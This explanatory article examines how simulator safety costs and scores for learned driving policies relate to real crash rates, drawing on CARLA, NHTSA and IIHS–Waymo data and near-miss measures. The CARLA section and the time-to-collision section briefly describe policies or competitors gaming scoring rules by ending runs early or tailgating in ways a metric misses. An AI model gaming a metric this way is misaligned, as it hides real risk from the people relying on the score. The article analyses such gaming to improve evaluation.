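# How well simulator safety metrics predict real-world risk for learned policies

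## Simulated safety costs and the risks they are meant to predict

A learned policy is a controller that learns from data or trial and error how to map observations to actions, rather than following hand-written rules. Such policies now drive cars and steer robots. Before a driving policy reaches a public road, developers usually run it for a long time in a simulator, a program that computes what the sensors would register, how the vehicle would move and what other road users would do. They count the simulated collisions, near misses and rule violations, and use the counts to help decide whether the policy is safe to deploy.

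They do so partly because the alternative is slow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The paper uses the term "Approval Trap" for the plan of building a system first and then proving it safe by field driving alone, which would need a substantial fleet and many years. Developers therefore use the simulated count as a proxy metric for harm on real roads, which is hard to measure directly. The count is useful only so far as it predicts that harm.

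### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Take a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 miles per hour while a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Ten times a second the simulator passes camera images and the car's speed to the policy, and the policy returns commands for steering and braking. The simulator then moves the car and the pedestrian and draws the next images. (Engineers call this a closed-loop test; an open-loop test only compares the policy's outputs with a recorded drive.)

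The policy may have learned by imitation or by reinforcement. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, in which training minimises the average difference between the policy's outputs and what human drivers did in the same recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions in the simulator and keeps those that earn more of a numerical reward.

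At every step the simulator can also compute a safety cost, a number that it assigns to unsafe behaviour. The simplest cost is 1 when the car touches the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Under that cost, a car that stops five metres short and a car that passes at half a metre both get a total of zero. A stricter cost assigns 1 to every step with a gap below one metre. But then a car that creeps past the pedestrian within that distance for a full second gets a total of 10, while a car that drives straight into the pedestrian, ending the run at once, may get only 2 or 3. These totals result from how the costs are defined rather than from coding errors.

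### Reward, cost and the limit d

Researchers usually write the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process the present state and the chosen action fix the odds of the next state, and each step brings a reward. The constrained version adds the cost as a separate signal with a ceiling:

maximise J_R(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T] ≤ d

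Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at each of T steps, and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. At the crossing, the reward might measure progress along the street. With the collision-only cost, a limit of d = 0.001 would allow one collision per thousand approaches. Some versions, such as the one in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), give later steps less weight.

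The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, explains why a designer might cap the collision rate instead of putting a fixed fine for each collision in the reward. Its example is a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Fixed fines are still used, for example in NVIDIA's sample reward for training driving models, which gives progress a weight of 1, a collision −10 and leaving the road −5.

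The ceiling applies to the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every run has the same J_C as one that incurs 500 in one run out of twenty and zero in the rest. The Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), mentions stricter constraints, such as a ceiling on the probability that the total cost passes some level, but tests algorithms against the average.

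Safety Gym also shows how much the designer's choices determine what counts as safe. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, and each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched or entered. Runs last 1,000 steps and the cost limit d is 25, so a robot can be unsafe in one step out of forty and still satisfy the constraint. Hitting the fragile vase adds no cost in the easier version of the goal task, but in the harder version the robot must avoid the vases. Ray and colleagues call d "a human-selected hyperparameter", and later papers use different values. On the successor benchmark, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the limit of 25, while *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets it to 0. A policy with an average cost of 10 would meet the first limit but not the second. Safety Gym was built to compare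 training algorithms, and nobody offered its costs as a forecast of injuries.

Driving benchmarks come closer to such a forecast, and they contain the same kind of choice. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs a public leaderboard with a top score of 100. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor:

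P = 1 / (1 + Σ_j c_j n_j)

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the weight of that type. A collision with a pedestrian weighs 1.0, with another vehicle 0.70 and with a static object 0.60; running a red light weighs 0.40 and running a stop sign 0.25. So a car that finishes its route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that finishes its route and runs four stop signs. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the previous version, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, 0.50 for a pedestrian and 0.80 for a stop sign. The pedestrian collision again gave 50, but the four stop signs gave 41. By the old rule the car that hit someone was the better driver.

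CARLA replaced the old rule in March 2025 because competitors had learned to end their runs early. If a car hit four other vehicles, spread evenly along the route, version 2.0 multiplied its score by 0.60 for each vehicle hit. The whole route scored 13 and the first half alone scored 18, so stopping halfway raised the score. Under version 2.1, the same driving scores 26 for the whole route and 21 for the first half.

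NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) is a contest set in scenes reconstructed from real drives. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring they used to develop an entry. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more sideways from its route; otherwise, the score depends on progress. A car that kills a pedestrian therefore gets the same score as one that rolls harmlessly onto the verge. The scoring code takes no account of traffic lights. On 22 October 2026, NVIDIA announced corrected results for existing entries after fixing a scoring error that had failed some runs for straying off the route when they had not.

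### Crashes per mile

The risk that matters to the public is the number of crashes per mile on real roads at each level of severity. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) uses the four severity levels of an industry standard, from S0 for cosmetic damage to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries. The real counts come from crash reports, which are themselves incomplete.

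The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system (ADS) is meant to drive. BMW's system, for example, works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour, so pedestrian crossings contribute little to its risk. A scenario is a single test that specifies a road layout, its conditions and how other road users behave over a short period. Myers and Saigol distinguish a description in words ("a pedestrian steps out from behind a van"), a version with ranges ("the car travels at 20 to 40 miles per hour") and a concrete version with every value fixed, which is the only one that can run in a simulator.

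The crash rate is then a sum over all the scenarios s in the ODD:

R_k(π) = Σ_s e(s) × P(crash of severity k | s, π)

The exposure e(s) is how often the car encounters scenario s per million miles, and the second factor is the probability that an encounter ends in a crash of severity k when policy π is driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) uses the same structure but also multiplies by the consequences of the crash to get a single figure for harm.

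A rare scenario can dominate the sum, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in a million miles a car meets 20,000 pedestrians in plain view at crossings and hits one in ten million of them, which contributes 0.002 expected crashes. Suppose it also meets 100 pedestrians who emerge from behind a vehicle and hits one in 2,000, which contributes 0.05, or 96% of the total. If the simulator makes hidden pedestrians too easy to see and so understates their crash probability fivefold, the total drops from 0.052 to 0.012. The same error for pedestrians in plain view would lower the total from 0.052 only to 0.0504.

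Each part of a simulation stands in for some part of this formula. The list of test scenarios, with any weights the developer attaches, replaces the exposure, so taking a plain average over the list means assuming that the car meets every scenario equally often. The models of sensors, vehicle motion and other people's behaviour together replace the crash probability, and the cost function defines what counts as a crash. An injury model, or the weights in a score like CARLA's, replaces the severity.

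The policy π also has to be defined carefully, because a car runs more than its learned policy. Using the same learned weights, Gao and colleagues measured an average score of 0.785 when the policy's plan went straight to the simulated car's controller and 0.908 when a rule-based layer set the speed first. A simulated result describes the complete system tested, so it carries over to the road only if the real car runs that same system.

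Exposure can be estimated from recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines it as the expected number of encounters per hour. The method labels the recordings with tags such as "leading vehicle" and "driving slower", then counts the combinations that make up a scenario. Op den Camp and de Gelder would take exposure from such data, and crash probabilities and consequences from simulation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises an objection to earlier work by de Gelder and colleagues that also applies to this approach, which is that exposure depends on the driving system too. Human drivers produced the recordings. An automated car that brakes earlier than they do will meet fewer pedestrians at short range and perhaps more impatient drivers close behind, so strictly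 the formula needs e(s, π).

Many simulated safety scores also don't account for distance driven, so a car that stops early can score well because it has fewer chances to collide. On one benchmark in Gao and colleagues' comparison, the driver-assistance model openpilot scored best of all the models on collision avoidance and time to collision. But it often stalled and completed only 22% of its routes on average, so Gao and colleagues left it out of the ranking.

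### Level, ranking and direction

The claim that simulated safety predicts real safety can mean three things. It can mean that the levels match, so a policy that has 2 crashes per million miles in simulation has about 2 on the road. It can mean that the rankings match, so ordering several policies by simulated crash rate also orders them by real crash rate. Or it can mean that changes go in the same direction, so a software update that lowers the simulated rate also lowers the real one. Direction is a ranking of just two versions, but it is treated separately because the two usually share most of their parts. Some simulator errors then affect both versions equally and cancel, but the true difference may be so small that the remaining errors obscure it.

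Two standard statistics summarise agreement across policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of simulated rates x and real rates y lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, near 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 on a falling line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks (1 for the lowest rate, 2 for the next) and so measures only whether the order agrees.

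Now take three policies, with all rates in crashes per million miles.

| Policy | Simulated rate | Real rate, first case | Real rate, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the first case both correlations are 1, although every simulated rate is double the real one. Neither correlation reveals the error, because multiplying every rate by the same factor preserves both the linear relationship and the ranking. This does no harm to a developer who only wants the best of the three policies, but it matters a good deal to a regulator. Myers and Saigol propose a maximum tolerable rate for each severity level. A similar test with a limit of 3 for the total would reject policy B on its simulated rate, although its real rate is well below the limit. If the simulator had halved the rates instead, the same test would have approved some policies whose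 real rates exceed the limit.

The second case changes only the real rate of policy A, from 1 to 3. The Spearman correlation falls to 0.5 and the Pearson correlation to 0.65. A developer who trusted the simulator would deploy A, although B is safer. If A were an update to B, the simulator would predict half as many crashes, but real crashes would rise by 50%. A correction factor would not help. B and C both crash at half their simulated rates, so a developer with road data on those two would also halve A's simulated rate and predict 1 instead of 3.

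A high Pearson correlation can hide this failure. Adding a fourth, very bad policy to the second case, with a simulated rate of 80 and a real rate of 40, raises the Pearson correlation to 0.999, even though A and B are still in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation rises only to 0.8. Studies that include a few deliberately poor policies will therefore tend to report high correlations, even though developers have to choose among the good ones.

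The number of policies also matters. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a simulator with no predictive value would still rank them correctly one time in six. Gao and colleagues compared six driving models and found that they ranked differently on recorded drives than in interactive simulation. They reported this as an observation and computed no rank statistic, because they had only six models and two had been trained in one of the simulators being compared.

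## Measuring risk on real roads: crashes and disengagements

Developers and regulators need real crash rates to check simulated ones. In the United States, most of the evidence comes from the Standing General Order, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has since 2021 required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The order covers crashes in which the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the system shut off or a human took over just before the collision.

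### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) gives the current reporting thresholds. A company has five days to report a crash of an ADS vehicle if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car was the striking vehicle. A crash is any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. An incident in which the automated car touched nothing also counts if someone alleges that its driving contributed to a collision between others.

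Before 16 June 2025, the order had no damage threshold. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another driver bumping an automated car, with damage below $1,000 and no need for hospital treatment or a tow truck. The company had to report that crash under the old version but no longer does. NHTSA dropped such cases because they seldom helped it find defects. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of safer driving.

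Human drivers report a far smaller share of their crashes than operators of automated cars do. Most states require a police report only for an injury or for damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many drivers don't report even those crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. An automated car records its own collisions, and its operator risks regulatory trouble by leaving one out. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, each party's velocity changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

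The order also doesn't require companies to report their mileage. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined, saying the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Outsiders can therefore calculate crash rates only for companies that choose to publish their mileage, and Waymo has been the only one to do so for driverless operation.

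### The IIHS comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the most careful independent attempt so far in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes (such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car), and two more with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

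The researchers read the written description of each of the 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car. To compare these with human driving, they used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

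| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 human drivers would have had over the same distance. One fewer crash would have made Waymo's Austin rate roughly half the human rate. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's Austin rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

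Whether Waymo looks safer or more dangerous than human drivers depends on the filter. Without it, Waymo's 372 driverless incidents among the 736 amount to 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate of 4.06. Teoh and colleagues checked the filter against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68% of the incidents they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had rejected. As a rough test, suppose that 16% of Waymo's 308 rejected driverless incidents showed such signs and that all of these should have counted. Waymo's total would then rise from 64 to about 113, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

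The results for individual crash types are less certain. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this estimate is based on two events. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to more than three times the human rate.

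### Why Waymo's percentages are different

Waymo's own record is longer, at 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

The IIHS headline figure of 68% differs partly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. The agreement is partly luck, because the underlying rates differ widely. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49.

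Waymo's rate for its own cars is higher because it counts every alleged injury. The IIHS researchers generally set aside cases such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. The human rate is higher because Waymo adjusts it twice. It first assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and dividing by 0.68 raises the rate by 47%. Then it weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

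H = Σ_a w_a × h_a

where h_a is the human crash rate in area a and w_a is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 5.2.

The choice of benchmark has a very large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo hardly drove in those years. As a result, Waymo's benchmark gives a 90% reduction for the city, while the IIHS rates give 76%. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS rates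 give the larger reductions, 81% and 77%, compared with 71% and 65% from Waymo's benchmarks. For a single city, the choice of benchmark is likely to change the estimate by ten percentage points or more.

Fleet and human crash rates must also count the same thing. Waymo reports that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 70% worse than them.

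### Objections to the comparison

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers would agree, since they call their own method of reading crash descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow. They also note that several studies using different methods have reached similar results. This is a fair response to doubts about the direction of the effect, but less so to doubts about its size.

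*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade association NAMIC asks for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Repair costs matter because a car with expensive sensors on its corners could crash less often and still cost more to insure.

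Another objection is that automated cars may help cause crashes that are officially someone else's fault, as most of their crashes are. In Land Line, a magazine for truckers, the engineer Missy Cummings describes automated vehicles hitting the doors of drivers who had just parked, and argues that competent human drivers have learned to anticipate such mistakes. Both comparisons include these crashes because neither filters by fault. If Waymo's cars were provoking many collisions, those collisions would appear in its totals. Still, the benefit is smallest where other people's reactions matter most. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear injury crashes are down by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

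Waymo's injury figures look better partly because its cars sometimes crash with nobody inside. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes, and 81% of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. But empty seats probably do not explain much of the gap, because Waymo's reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is also 82%, and airbag deployment should depend less on who is inside.

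The average human crash rate also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo responds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

Measuring risk from company data also depends on trusting the companies' reports. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). NHTSA says it compares company reports with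 police reports, news coverage and complaints, which should catch most serious omissions. It can't check mileage this way because it doesn't collect mileage data.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Injury crashes are common enough to count. Deaths are not, and the statistics of rare events set a hard limit on what a fleet's record can show. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

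e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without an event, then, the rate could still be as high as three per million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in 2016 to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, all driven without a death. The relative error on a count of k events is about 1.96/√k, so estimating the rate itself to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the same death rate.

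Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first RAND figure, but mileage alone doesn't show that the company has passed RAND's test, which requires zero deaths and uses a rate for all American roads, including motorways. The IIHS data provide a better benchmark. On comparable city streets, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. It had none, but a fleet with the same fatal-crash rate as human drivers would also have had none one time in three.

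At the human rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. The State Assembly's paper reports two deaths in all automated-vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021. If those deaths occurred in separate crashes involving Waymo cars, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate, and the data would narrowly fail to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. One fatal crash or none would be few enough to show this. Even with none, the data would show only that Waymo's rate is below 1.1, half the human rate. Waymo would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash to show a 90% reduction.

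There is stronger evidence on serious injuries than on deaths. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. This is also good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it assumes that deaths fall along with serious injuries.

Waymo's software changes over time, but all these calculations treat it as one unchanging driver. If an update introduced a new kind of error last month, the 200 million miles driven before the update are no evidence about that error.

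### Disengagements

Because crashes are rare, journalists and researchers long used disengagements, which are more frequent. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

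A failure of the technology shows up in the logs, but whether safety "required" a takeover is a judgement that the test driver makes in about a second and the company reviews afterwards. The state was also inconsistent about what the rule covered. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the definition.

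The number of disengagements is a poor guide to crash risk because it depends partly on when operators are told to take over and where the cars are tested. The rate of crashes that operators prevent is the disengagement rate D multiplied by q, the share of disengagements that would otherwise have ended in a crash. Suppose one company tells its operators to take over at the first doubt. They do so once every 1,000 miles, and one takeover in 2,000 prevents a crash. A second company tells its operators to wait. They take over once every 10,000 miles, and one takeover in 50 prevents a crash. The first company reports ten times as many disengagements per mile, yet without its operators it would have 0.5 extra crashes per million miles, compared with 2 for the second. A company can also lower D by testing on wide, quiet roads, or raise it by ordering a manual takeover near every school, without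 changing its software.

California's rules made it very hard to check whether companies with more disengagements also have more crashes. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service, so the fleet with by far the best-documented crash record was exempt for most of its driving. Most of the companies that did file reports drove too little to have a meaningful crash rate. The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers 9 million test miles across all permit holders and states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

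A disengagement can itself be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. According to the State Assembly's paper, the system had probably mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. In an annual table of disengagements, this event would count the same as an operator braking as a precaution.

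California has now given the measure up. The new rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April, take effect in stages and end disengagement reports. The DMV's reason was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", though the industry had also opposed expanding them. Companies must instead report:

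- system failures that make a test driver take over;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue unaided;
- hard braking during tests, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more;
- crashes, in the federal format, whatever the permit;
- total miles driven.

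The last item fills the gap NHTSA left, but only for one state. The first item may create a new gap, because a system failure means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. An operator who grabs the wheel because a fully working policy has misjudged a cyclist may not have to report the intervention. Developers of learned policies most want their simulators to find misjudgements of this kind.

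### Choosing a real outcome for a simulator

A claim about a simulator can be tested only against an outcome that happens often enough to measure. At Waymo's own rates, its vehicles would have to drive the following distances to record the 96 events needed to estimate a rate to within 20%.

| Real outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact reported under the pre-2025 rules | 7.4 | 13 million |
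| Crash a reasonable person would report to police | 1.28 | 75 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 140 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 330 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | about 9 billion |

Injury crashes are currently the best compromise for checking whether a simulator gets the number of crashes right, but the simulated event has to match. A safety cost that registers any contact between two vehicles corresponds to the first row, and comparing it with police reports would make the simulator seem several times too pessimistic. If a score penalises only the collisions a car causes, as the one for NVIDIA's contest does, the real crashes need to be filtered by fault too. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Counting only those 10 lowers the comparison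 figure from 1.28 to 0.2.

Testing on real roads whether an update makes a policy safer can take hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose a simulator predicts that an update will cut injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of confirming that, a company would need to drive about 530 million miles with each version, roughly twice what Waymo has driven in total. Counting all reported contacts instead would reduce the requirement to 47 million miles each, but most of those contacts are scrapes. Counting near misses could give an answer even sooner, if they correlate with crashes.

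Ranking policies by real-world safety requires crash counts and mileage for several policies on similar roads. No public American data set provides these yet, although California's mileage reports could begin to. Disengagement rates are not a substitute because they depend on operators' instructions as well as the software. A developer can still learn from a single disengagement by replaying the recording and simulating what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened.

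## Near-miss measures and their link to crashes

An intersection may have only one or two crashes a year, too few to assess its safety quickly. Since the late 1960s, traffic engineers have therefore also counted conflicts, encounters in which two road users would probably have collided if neither had braked or swerved. Conflicts are thousands of times more frequent than crashes, so a few days of counting them can replace years of crash records, as long as places with more conflicts also have more crashes. A developer who penalizes every simulated near miss relies on the same relationship, but needs it to hold for driving policies as well as for places.

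### Three measures

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another in the same lane,

TTC = g / (v_F − v_L)

where g is the gap from bumper to bumper, v_F is the follower's speed and v_L is the leader's. If the gap is 20 metres and closes at 8 metres per second, the TTC is 2.5 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the formula predicts no collision and the TTC is infinite. Engineers usually count an encounter as a conflict when its TTC drops below 1.5 seconds. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment of a Vehicle-to-Infrastructure based Road Hazard Warning system* (2020) traces that threshold to software from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the American roads agency.

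Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking with which the follower can still avoid contact:

a = (v_F − v_L)² / (2g)

In the same example, the required deceleration is 64/40, or 1.6 metres per second squared, which is mild. The formula assumes the driver brakes immediately. A driver who needs a second to reach the brake has only 12 metres left and must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared.

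Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second one arriving there:

PET = t(second arrives) − t(first leaves)

If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path at 12.0 seconds and the car reaches that spot at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. The calculation needs no assumption about what anyone would have done next. But Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that PET can be calculated only after the event, so a car cannot use it as a warning. That doesn't matter to a developer who scores finished simulator runs. A more serious problem is that a car that brakes violently, stops just short of the pedestrian and then waits gets a long PET, as if the encounter had been safe.

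Salah and colleagues conclude from their review of 56 sources that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict.

### Scenes that TTC gets wrong

Suppose a car follows five metres behind another, both travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour). Its time to collision (TTC) is infinite and its required deceleration is zero. If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the follower takes one second to respond, then brakes equally hard, the follower has one metre left when it starts to brake and is closing at 8 metres per second. It hits the leader an eighth of a second later. If the leader does not brake, the drive contains no conflict by either measure.

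Suppose a car rolls forward in a queue at 1 metre per second and is 1.2 metres from the car in front. Its TTC is 1.2 seconds, so it counts as a conflict, although braking at about 0.4 metres per second squared would avoid contact. A policy that learned to minimise low-TTC events could improve its score by leaving larger gaps in queues while continuing to tailgate on the motorway. Adding required deceleration as a second test would remove the false alarm in the queue but would still miss the tailgating.

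Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors systematically in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*. They simulated 5,050 drives of 400 metres each on a three-lane highway, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlling the test car. Fifty of the drives ended in a crash. For each moment, the researchers used the other cars' later movements to compute whether any combination of braking and steering could still have prevented a crash. This showed them when each crash became unavoidable. A good measure should raise an alarm before that point and raise none on drives without a crash.

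One study compared time-to-collision (TTC) with two more elaborate measures. Like TTC, the PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed and heading, but it measures how hard the test car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision. MPrISM, which NHTSA proposed, assumes that one other car moves in the most dangerous way it can and the test car makes the best possible response.

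In one of the crashes, a car from the next lane cut in sharply, and only MPrISM raised an alarm. TTC did not because the other car was not yet in the test car's lane, and PCM did not because the test car would have had room to swerve if the other car had held its course. In another crash, both cars moved into the same lane at once and all three measures failed. TTC predicted no collision because the car ahead was faster, and MPrISM failed because it represents each car as a single circle. MPrISM also raised false alarms during an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre and a harmless lane change.

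Across all the drives, MPrISM detected the largest share of the dangerous moments, but a larger share of its alarms were false. TTC had the weakest overall trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. The study's one real crash happened at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, when a driver failed to yield. MPrISM raised an alarm 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable, and PCM did so 0.5 seconds before. TTC raised no alarm because the other car came from the side.

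One simulated drive in a hundred ended in a crash, which makes every measure look more reliable than it would be on the road. *PRISMA* (2023) gives the American crash rate as about 1.3 per million vehicle kilometres. Suppose a measure catches 90% of crashes and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe drives. In the simulated set, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In a million kilometres of ordinary driving, divided into drives of the same length, it would raise about one correct alarm and 25,000 false ones. *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a companion paper by Yan, Feng and colleagues, also assumes perfect perception of the surrounding cars.

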